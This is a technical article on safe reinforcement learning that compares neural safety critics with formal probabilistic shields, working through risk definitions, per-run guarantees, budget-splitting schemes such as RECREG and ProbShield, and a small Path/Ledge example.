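# Neural safety critics and symbolic shields in reinforcement learning: data requirements and formal guarantees

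## Two ways to judge an action before it is taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Its applications include board games, robotics and autonomous driving. The agent starts without knowing which actions work, so it will try some bad ones, and outside a simulation a bad action can break a robot or injure a person. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to make such harm rare or impossible, while the agent learns and afterwards.

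Safety critics and shields can both check an action before the agent takes it. A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that uses recorded experience to estimate how likely an action is to end in harm. A shield uses a formal specification of what must never happen and a model of the environment to compute whether an action is safe, and it blocks or replaces actions that fail the test. Developers must supply very different things for each, and the two fail in different ways.

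### States, actions and exploration

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward over a run. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

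The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent normally has no access to $P$ and sees only the states that follow its actions.

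We use one small example throughout. An agent stands on a Path and has to reach a Goal. It can also get there along a Ledge, but it can fall off.

| State | Action | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Path | detour | Goal, with probability 1 |
| Path | approach | Ledge, with probability 1 |
| Ledge | cross | Goal with probability 0.95, fall with probability 0.05 |
| Ledge | retreat | Path with probability 0.99, fall with probability 0.01 |

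The Goal and the fall both end the run. The fall is the only unsafe state, one that the safety requirement forbids, and each entry into an unsafe state counts as one violation. The table does not specify rewards, but if the detour takes longer or earns less, the agent has a reason to try the Ledge.

The agent will probably try the Ledge anyway, because it has to explore. An agent that always repeats its best action so far never finds out whether another is better, so learning algorithms make it try others. A common rule is to pick a random action on a fixed share of the steps, such as one in ten. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that exploring is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, and some of them can destroy it or trap it in states it cannot leave. More purposeful exploration might be worse than random moves, since an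 agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get further into trouble.

### Why penalties and cost limits leave training unsafe

The obvious remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. But unless someone builds in knowledge of the danger beforehand, the agent has to enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid them, because a penalty it has never received cannot influence its estimates.

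The size of the penalty is a further difficulty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, analysed a chain of four states in which every ordinary step costs 1 and the unsafe state lies nearer to the start than the goal does. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, the best policy heads straight for it, because that ends the run sooner and saves steps. When actions have certain outcomes, the penalty has to exceed 2 before the best policy goes to the goal. For tasks in which the agent must reach some end state, they derived the critical reward for entering an unsafe state:

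$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that do reach an end. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. The optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state when the reward is below this value, but not when it is above it. Calculating $D$ and $C$ requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. The practical algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimates the penalty during learning, and in an environment with random outcomes it raises the penalty a little each time the agent enters an unsafe state. Simply choosing an enormous penalty makes learning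 slower. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent penalised early for entering water learned to avoid it and never completed its task.

Even where a penalty works, it combines two quantities that a designer may want to keep separate. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the example of a chemical plant that can explode. The reward represents the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to measure an explosion that may kill people in units of yield. A penalty also doesn't show how probable an explosion remains under the learned policy, or let the designer set an upper limit on that probability.

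A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost to each transition, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of a run and $J_C$ its expected total cost. A popular way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ for as long as the estimated cost exceeds the budget.

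The constraint limits the average cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten incurs four times that budget. They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. On the one task used to test all five, only constrained policy optimisation kept its mean cost within budget, at 19. Its worst tenth of runs still averaged 139, and it had nearly stopped doing the task. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, which had mean costs of 47 to 52. All of these figures describe policies after training.

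This objection loses some of its force if the cost is defined differently. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a failure costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost. Expected cost therefore equals the probability of failure, and the budget limits that probability. However, the constraint still applies to the policy that the algorithm is looking for, and the agent has to act with many other policies before it finds that one. According to *ProSh* (2025), Lagrangian methods converge toward a safe policy but give no formal guarantee during training or for the final policy. Some newer work imposes the constraint on every policy that the agent executes. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constraint holds throughout learning with high probability, but it still limits expected cost, so a single run may exceed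 the limit.

Violations during training also have a statistical cause. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates inside two standard algorithms with the true values, measured as averages over 1,000 runs, and found the estimates consistently too low. An algorithm that selects actions for their low estimated cost tends to select ones whose cost it has underestimated, so the agent takes actions that are less safe than they appear. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The smaller estimate is 8 three times out of four, so on average it is 9, which is below the true cost.

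Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent must fail a few times if it learns purely by acting and its only safety information is a signal that a failure has just happened. Better optimisation cannot remove this limit. To avoid the first failure, the agent needs safety information from another source.

### Risk, minimum risk and policy risk

Checking actions one at a time requires a numerical estimate of each action's risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking that action in a given state. This probability has to cover later steps as well as the next one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

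Once later steps count, the risk of an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, and there are two natural ways to fill that in. Policy risk assumes that a particular policy $\pi$ chooses all later actions. With $Q$ for the risk of an action and $V$ for the risk of being in a state,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

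Minimum risk assumes that every later action is the safest one available:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'), \qquad V_{\min}(s') = \min_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')$$

In both cases $V$ is 1 at an unsafe state and 0 at a state where the run ends safely. $Q$ and $V$ always stand for risk here, although they stand for expected reward in most of the reinforcement learning literature. Minimum risk is at most policy risk for every policy.

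The action "retreat" on the Ledge shows the difference between minimum risk and policy risk. It usually puts the agent back on the Path, and the later risk depends on what the agent does there. Minimum risk is calculated for the safest continuation, while policy risk is calculated for the current policy, under which the agent may return to the Ledge repeatedly and risk falling each time. Minimum risk is therefore appropriate if something can step in later and force safe behaviour, and policy risk is appropriate if the policy stays in control.

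A check on actions also needs a threshold, which is the highest risk it allows, and often a horizon, which is the number of future steps over which it counts risk. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a finite horizon is useful because an event with some small probability at every step will eventually happen if the run never ends, so almost every action can look unacceptable. For a horizon of $h$ steps, the same equations apply, with the risk over $h$ steps on the left and the risk over $h-1$ steps on the right.

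### The same recursion with and without a model

Each equation above expresses the risk of an action in terms of the risk of the states that may follow. Shields and critics both use this relation, but they get $P$ from different sources.

For a shield, $P$ is part of the environment model, a description of the safety-relevant states and of what each action can lead to. A program sets $V$ to 1 for the unsafe states and to 0 for all others, then applies the minimum-risk equation repeatedly. After $h$ rounds it has the minimum risk over $h$ steps for every state and action. The agent does not have to move for this, and nobody has to fall. (Some shields use a model without probabilities and reject any action after which the environment could force a violation.)

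A critic has no $P$, only a record of transitions: in state $s$ the agent took action $a$, arrived in $s'$, and there took action $a'$. Each record yields a target $y$, which is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe, 0 if the run ended safely, and otherwise the critic's present estimate $Q(s',a')$. In the simplest version, with a table of estimates, the algorithm shifts the old value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the target:

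$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

A single target can be far off, but over many visits each successor occurs about as often as its probability under $P$. The average target therefore approaches the sum in the policy-risk equation, provided that the estimates for the successors are correct. For the action "cross", a shield takes the probability 0.05 directly from its model. A critic has to estimate it from many crossings, each recorded as 0 or 1, and some of them must be falls for the average to approach 0.05.

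*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) replaces the table with a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. It also multiplies the next state's estimate by a discount factor. A factor below 1 limits how far back a failure affects the estimates, so the output understates the danger of distant failures.

Shields that work with probabilities usually compute minimum risk, and deep critics usually estimate policy risk, but this pairing is a convention rather than a mathematical necessity. Either quantity can be computed from a model or learned from experience. The same update estimates minimum risk if its target uses the smallest estimate over all $a'$, and Geibel and Wysotzki note that a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, can find minimum-risk policies. Because this target takes a minimum over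 noisy estimates, the downward bias that Gao and colleagues describe becomes a concern.

A shield offers a guarantee that depends on a model, while a critic offers an estimate that depends on data. A shield can protect the agent from its first action onwards, but only "within the assumed model", as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) put it in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can make a vision system recognise an obstacle correctly. Someone also has to write the model, which is work that a critic avoids. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that it is easy to recognise that a robot has fallen but hard to specify in advance all the conditions that lead to a fall, and a critic only needs the falls to be recognised. However, it must have examples of failure, from the agent itself,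 a simulator or old records, and where those examples are scarce, its estimate may be wrong without any outward sign.

### Origins

The two approaches developed in separate communities. Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, and in particular from runtime enforcement, which corrects a system's behaviour while it runs. Supervisory control theory already included a related idea in the 1980s, in which a high-level controller can disable some actions of the controllers below it. In 2015 Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents. They computed the shield before training from a coarse abstraction of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must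 always or never happen. The shield was meant to enforce the specification during and after learning, however slowly the agent learned. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer published a closely related method, developed independently, that relied on a theorem prover and covered continuous systems.

Learned estimates of risk date back to at least 2001, when Geibel defined risk as the probability of entering an error state. He and Wysotzki later applied a learning algorithm to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where tank level and concentrations had to stay within limits with a prescribed probability. Other researchers learned a "safety function" from data, together with a backup policy to recover a plant from critical states. Deep safety critics followed in 2020, when Srinivasan and colleagues trained one for simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, and Bharadhwaj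 and colleagues deliberately trained one to overestimate the probability of failure.

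## What a probabilistic shield promises over a whole run

A probabilistic shield compares the minimum risk of each proposed action with a threshold. Suppose the threshold in the Path and Ledge example is 0.02. "Approach" and "retreat" each have a minimum risk of 0.01, and "cross" has 0.05, so the shield blocks only "cross". The figure for "approach" assumes the safest continuation, which is to retreat immediately and then take the detour. But the shield also allows the agent to approach and retreat indefinitely. Each round carries a 1% chance of falling, so although every action's minimum risk is below the threshold, the chance of a fall within 100 rounds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

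Minimum risk is the risk if the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but the shield does not make it do so. The shield only checks at each step that a safe enough continuation exists, and it does not lower the allowed risk to account for the risk of earlier steps. A finite horizon changes little, because the shield restarts the count of $h$ steps at every step.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, because a fixed threshold would leave the agent with no allowed action in states where every action carries a large risk. If no action passes, the shield falls back on the safest one. In the notation of Heck and colleagues, an action passes if $\delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$, so with $\delta = 0.5$ it may be up to twice as risky as the safest action.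 This rule happens to stop the loop on the Path, because the detour has no risk and so only actions with zero risk pass. A variant that allows a fixed amount of extra risk does not stop the loop.

Neither version limits the risk over a whole run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) notes that the 2018 approach gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and may violate safety in practice. When Heck and colleagues tested a simulated power-management task, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The probability was the same with the fixed-amount shield, whether the limit for the run was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2.

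### Whether past risks should count

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents the design choice as a thought experiment. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes the risky action B at most once and otherwise takes A. The agent has survived its first move, and the shield must now either allow B or block it.

The shield can allow B whatever the agent did before, because taking only A afterwards would still satisfy the specification. The review prefers this rule. It extends the logic of absolute shields, which permit any action after which they can still keep the agent safe, and a program can compute it in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. But the same reasoning applies at the next step, so the agent may take B every time and break the limit.

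The shield can instead allow B only if the agent has not already taken it. Permissive policies take this approach, specifying sets of allowed actions such that every way of choosing among them meets the limit. According to the review, they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they block actions because of earlier risks even when those risks caused no harm.

The shield can instead forbid B outright. That works in the review's environment, but in general such a shield can block every action even though safe policies exist. For example, if an agent starts on the Ledge, both of its actions carry some risk, so a shield that forbids all risky actions leaves it no action to take, even though retreating and then taking the detour has a total risk of only 0.01.

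A promise about the whole run applies from its start, so it also covers the runs in which the agent fell on its first visit to the Ledge. With a limit of 0.02 for the run, two visits use up $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$, and a third would bring the total to 0.0297. The shield therefore has to block a third visit, even if the agent returned safely from the first two. The complaint about risks already survived has some force, because that agent is in the same position as one that has just started, and it seems odd to treat them differently.

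Refusing only the third approach requires memory. Many permissive policies base their allowed actions only on the current state, so they would have to forbid "approach" altogether, since allowing it once means allowing it always. An earlier shield of this type gradually enlarged the set of allowed actions in each state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as sound but overly conservative. Heck and colleagues add that finding permissive policies with the best overall score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

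### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

When safety must be absolute, a shield can make every policy safe without ever interfering with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the safety limit is a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For each such limit, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

The proof for a risk limit of 0.5 uses a fair coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms therefore permits an unsafe policy, while a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a safe one. When the agent proposes the fatal action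 in room 1, the right decision depends on what it would have done in room 2, and a shield that observes only the current run doesn't have that information.

A shield therefore has to assume something about the other room. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the safest behaviour everywhere outside the current run. With $\nu$ for the limit on the run and $s_0$ for the starting state, it allows the action $a_t$ as long as

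$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big] \;\le\; \nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the observed run up to step $k$, given the agent's choices. Each bracket measures how much riskier the chosen action was than the safest one. On the Path with $\nu = 0.02$, the first approach adds 0.01 and the second adds $0.99 \times 0.01$, for a total of 0.0199. The third would exceed 0.02, so the shield refuses it and stops the loop at the right place. In the two rooms it fails, because either fatal action alone adds exactly 0.5 and the shield allows both. All it promises is that the choices along any one run are choices that some safe policy could have made.

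The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. This keeps every policy within the limit, but it blocks even the first approach. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was almost as restrictive as a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions.

A better compromise is what Heck and colleagues call a saturated shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One saturated shield permits the fatal action only in room 1, and another permits it only in room 2. They prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. The procedure starts from a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of histories and proposed choices. It adds a choice whenever the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows would still respect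 the limit. The order of the log matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little risk within the limit for a useful one later.

The same procedure can also work online, adding the agent's own proposals between runs, but it must not add them during a run. Otherwise the shield would allow the fatal action in room 1 on the runs that lead there and the fatal action in room 2 on the others, and the total risk would be 1.

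On a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.240. The classical shield allowed 21% of its actions. The shield built online allowed 54%, with a measured risk of 0.160, and the one built from a log allowed 66%, with a risk of 0.200. The gain depended heavily on the agent, since all three shields allowed about 72% when a random agent performed the same task. In most test cases, the log-based shield needed about 40,000 construction steps to nearly reach its final permissiveness. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, and they require full knowledge of the environment's probabilities.

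### Dividing a risk budget over the steps

A simpler repair gives each step its own share of the risk allowed for the run. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses two policies: a task policy that pursues reward, and a backup policy that aims to minimise the probability of a violation. At step $t$ the task policy proposes an action $a$, and the shield computes the risk of taking $a$ and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this risk is below the threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent takes $a$; otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. In exact mode, the transition probabilities are known and the backup policy is the safest possible, so the computed risk is the minimum achievable after taking $a$.

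Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. From every starting state, the backup policy alone has a risk below $\varepsilon$, and the thresholds satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon$$

By the theorem, the shielded agent violates the safety requirement with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the task policy does. The backup policy only has to be safe enough at the start of the run, not the safest possible.

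The proof has two cases. If the shield never accepted an action from the task policy, the backup policy acted throughout, and its risk is below $\varepsilon$ by assumption. If the shield last accepted such an action at step $t$, the check at that step guarantees a risk below $\varepsilon_t$ from then on, because only the backup policy acts afterwards. The proof's bound on the risk before $t$ is the sum of the earlier thresholds, $\varepsilon_0 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. The two bounds add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

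The bound for the time before $t$ leaves out one case. When the backup policy acts between two accepted task actions, the check on the earlier action covers the risk, because it includes the risk of switching to the backup policy. But if the backup policy acts from the start and the shield accepts a task action only later, no check covers the period before that action. The assumption about the starting state limits the risk in that period to $\varepsilon$, and the thresholds then allow more risk in addition.

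The Ledge provides a counterexample. The agent starts there with $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and a threshold of 0.002 for the first step, 0.012 for the second, and 0.001 for all later steps together. The backup policy retreats and takes the detour, with a risk of 0.01, so both assumptions hold. At the first step every action has a risk of at least 0.01, so the backup policy takes over and retreats, with a 1% chance of falling. On the Path the task policy proposes "approach", and the shield accepts because the risk of 0.01 is below 0.012. Back on the Ledge the backup policy has to retreat again, with another 1% chance of falling. The remaining thresholds are too small to allow another approach. The total risk is 0.0199, above the promised 0.015.

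The argument does support a weaker bound, the sum of the thresholds plus the backup policy's risk from the starting state. In the worst case this is almost $2\varepsilon$. The original statement holds whenever the backup policy has no risk at the start, as on the Path. Otherwise, the designer can restore it by subtracting the initial risk from $\varepsilon$ before dividing up the rest. In the counterexample this would leave 0.005, too little for any approach.

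The budget $\varepsilon$ has to be divided among the steps, and whatever a step does not use is not carried over to later steps. An equal split over $T$ steps sets $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon/T$, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is typically overly conservative. With a budget of 0.02 and ten steps, each step gets 0.002, and an agent starting on the Path can never approach the Ledge. For runs without a fixed end, they suggest a series such as $\varepsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$, which adds up to $\varepsilon$. With the same 0.02 budget, the first step gets 0.0122 and the third gets 0.0014, so the agent may approach the Ledge only once, on the first step.

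For practical use they describe a residual budget, which carries the unused part forward. After each step the shield subtracts only the immediate risk $r$ of a violation and adjusts the remainder for the fact that the agent has survived. A natural way to write this is

$$b' = \frac{b - r}{1 - r}$$

Starting from $b = 0.02$, the budget is 0.0101 after the first retreat and about 0.0001 after the second. The agent can approach exactly twice, which is the number of approaches that a limit of 0.02 on the run allows. But Theorem 1 does not cover this scheme, because the thresholds no longer add up to $\varepsilon$. The first two steps alone have thresholds of 0.02 each.

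A more substantial problem is that this formula gives every possible next state the same budget. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an action leads with probability 0.4 to a state from which a violation is certain one step later, and otherwise to a state where the agent may take a further risk of 0.45. The shield accepts the action because 0.4 is below 0.5. If the agent reaches the second state, the budget is still 0.5, so the shield accepts the further risk as well. The total probability of a violation is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.67$, which exceeds the limit.

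### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

ProbShield, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, avoids this by letting different next states have different budgets. It attaches to each state a number $q$, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a violation still permitted from there. At the start $q$ equals the limit for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a level $\alpha(s')$ to every state that may follow, under two conditions:

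$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the minimum risk from $s'$. The condition on the left keeps the average level from rising, and the one on the right prevents the agent from assigning a state less risk than it unavoidably has. (The agent may also choose at random between actions, in which case the left-hand condition applies to the average over them.)

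Any memoryless policy in this enlarged environment, meaning one that depends only on the current state and safety level, keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. The average level starts at the limit and can never rise. An unsafe state has a minimum risk of 1, so its level must be 1, and the probability of having entered an unsafe state can therefore never exceed the average level.

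In the two-room example, the agent must assign its levels before the coin lands. It can give room 1 a level of 1 and room 2 a level of 0, or the reverse. It can also give each room 0.5, and then it may take the fatal action with probability one half in either room. This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because their shields receive only the history and the proposed choice, whereas here the agent also states how much risk it reserves for the outcomes that do not occur.

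The bound $\beta$ must not be lower than the true minimum risk, or the guarantee fails. Ordinary value iteration, which applies the minimum-risk equation repeatedly, approaches the true value from below, so it understates the risk if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that yield certified upper bounds. With a tight bound, the best policy in the enlarged environment earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit, including policies that depend on the history. The safety level supplies the memory those policies need.

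This generality makes learning harder because the agent must choose a number for every possible successor as well as an action, and the set of choices grows quickly with the number of successors. The method also requires the transition probabilities of the safety-relevant part of the environment. *ProSh* applies a similar idea without a known model, but its budget is an expected discounted cost instead of a probability, and its counterparts to the two conditions hold only approximately.

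### RECREG and ProbShield in four environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with the exact mode of RECREG on four small simulated tasks. Both methods had access to the transition probabilities. Each safety figure is the measured probability of completing a run without a violation.

| Environment | Target safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
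|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | −21.355 ± 0.240 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | −25.964 ± 1.040 | 0.990 ± 0.005 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.933 ± 0.067 | 0.978 ± 0.011 |
| ColourBombV2 | 0.99 | 26.294 ± 0.359 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 19.046 ± 1.490 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.995 ± 0.001 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.966 ± 0.006 | 0.993 ± 0.003 |

RECREG earned a higher return than ProbShield in all four environments and was also safer in three. ProbShield's set of possible policies includes nearly optimal ones, so its lower returns must come from the difficulty of finding them. Goodall and Belardinelli give the same explanation, noting that the enlarged action space scales poorly with the number of actions and successors. In the fourth environment, MediaStreaming, RECREG failed in 4.9% of runs and ProbShield in 1.0%, so some of the difference in return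 there may reflect RECREG's additional risk.

Two measured values fall below their targets. RECREG reached 0.951 in MediaStreaming against a target of 0.96, and ProbShield reached 0.985 in ColourBombV2 against a target of 0.99. Goodall and Belardinelli state that both methods satisfy the constraint in every environment "up to empirical error". The error margins are compatible with that, although RECREG's shortfall of 0.009 is as large as its stated margin. For ProbShield, a theorem also rules out a true value below the target, provided that the program implements the method correctly. RECREG has less theoretical support, because its proof does not cover the opening stretch under the backup policy and its theorem does not cover the residual budget. Its shortfall in MediaStreaming may be due to chance or to a real excess of risk.

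## Learning a safety critic from recorded failures

RECREG and ProbShield both had access to the transition probabilities in those tests. When these probabilities are unavailable, a safety critic can estimate risk from a record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. The training procedure is short, but the estimate is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on which policy it assumes and how heavily training discounts distant failures.

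### From a fall to an estimate

For safety information, this training needs only a binary signal, which is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. After every step, the program adds a record to a replay buffer, from which it later draws random batches for training. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' version, each record holds the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the failure signal for the next state.

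As in the table version described earlier, the critic's own estimate for the next state stands in for the later steps. With $I(s)$ for the failure signal, Srinivasan and colleagues use the target

$$y = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

This is called a Bellman target. Because of the discount factor $\gamma$, a fall on the next step counts as $\gamma$ rather than 1. Since $y$ contains the network's own output, each weight update would also shift the target, so the program computes $Q(s',a')$ with a copy of the network whose weights lag behind the current ones.

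Repeated updates spread information about a fall back to earlier actions. Suppose the agent approaches the Ledge, tries to cross and falls. The first updates raise the estimate for "cross". They don't change the estimate for "approach", because approaching led only to the Ledge. That estimate rises later, when the program draws the "approach" record again and the target includes the higher estimate for "cross". A table of estimates would need these updates for every state separately. Updating a neural network also changes its output for similar states, so it produces estimates for places where the agent has never fallen, which may be right or wrong.

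A program can also train the critic on observed outcomes instead of the critic's own estimates. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the run survived the next $H$ steps, then train the critic as an ordinary classifier on these labels. With longer horizons, the critic caught more of the failures that build up slowly, but it was harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The labels also depend on the policy that was acting during the recording. A program can recompute a Bellman target with a different action $a'$ in the stored next state, but the recording doesn't show whether the robot would have survived the next $H$ steps under a different policy.

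### Testing a proposed action

In a state with two actions, the agent can look up the risk estimate for each. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so Srinivasan and colleagues sample a set of candidate actions from the task policy, discard those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and choose among the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In their experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot and limited how much reward it could still earn in that run. While the critic is still learning, the agent favors candidates just below the threshold, because their outcomes show most clearly whether the critic has drawn the boundary in the right place.

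Bharadhwaj and colleagues adjust the threshold after every round of training:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - F)$$

where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable failure rate and $F$ the rate in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.1$ and $F = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.0005. If the agent has recently failed more often than $\chi$ allows, the threshold is negative and the test should reject everything. In their practical version they draw 100 candidates and take the least risky one that passes, or the least risky overall if none passes. Read literally, both rules select the same action, so the threshold has no effect on the choice.

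Both methods can only choose among actions that the task policy proposes. If that policy rarely brakes, a hundred candidates may include no braking action, and even the least risky candidate may be dangerous.

### Whose future the critic predicts

A state can satisfy every safety constraint now and still lead to a violation under the current policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, the states that are acceptable now, from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy stays safe. A critic has to predict whether a state belongs to something like the feasible set, which changes with the policy.

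The action $a'$ in the Bellman target determines which policy's risk the critic learns. If the program takes $a'$ from the record, the critic learns the risk of a mixture of the policies that filled the buffer. If the program samples $a'$ from the current policy, the critic learns that policy's risk, even from old records. If the program always chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk, the critic learns the minimum risk.

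The table gives the exact solutions for the Path and Ledge example without a discount. A critic would approach them with enough data.

| Assumption about later actions | approach | retreat | cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest possible (minimum risk) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Uniformly random | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Always retreats from the Ledge, approaches half the time | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 0.050 |
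| Always retreats from the Ledge, approaches 90% of the time | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.050 |

Under the random policy, the agent at the Ledge crosses half the time, with a 5% risk, and retreats half the time, with a 1% risk, so each visit carries an average risk of 3%. The agent returns to the Ledge with probability $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.2475$, so the risk of "approach" is $0.03/(1-0.2475)$, or 0.040. For a policy that always retreats from the Ledge and approaches with probability $p$, the risk of "approach" is $0.01/(1-0.99p)$.

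With a threshold of 0.02, the critic for the random policy rejects both "approach" and "retreat". The critic for the policy that approaches half the time accepts both, and the critic for the policy that approaches 90% of the time rejects both. Minimum risk is 0.01 in every case because it does not account for the repetition that allowed the loop in the previous section.

Policy risk can still favor the wrong action. In the last row, neither action on the Ledge passes the test, so the agent takes the one with the lower policy risk, "cross". That is correct if the policy will keep returning to the Ledge. But if the filter will block the next approach, retreating has a risk of 0.01, one-fifth that of crossing.

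For this reason, Srinivasan and colleagues define their critic for the policy left after the critic has removed risky actions. They argue that data from an early, random policy make even careful actions look dangerous, because reckless actions follow them in the data. The example supports this argument, because once the filter blocks "cross", a random policy always retreats from the Ledge and approaches half the time, so the risk of "approach" drops from 0.040 to 0.0198 and the action just passes the filter.

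But the definition is circular and doesn't always have a solution. Suppose the task policy would choose "approach" 90% of the time. If the filter allows this, the risk of "approach" is at least 0.05, whether the agent then crosses or retreats, so the filter should block it. If the filter blocks it, the agent always takes the detour from the Path. The risk of a single approach is then only 0.01, so the filter should allow it. If the network changes gradually, its risk estimate would presumably hover around the threshold, and the filter would let some approaches through.

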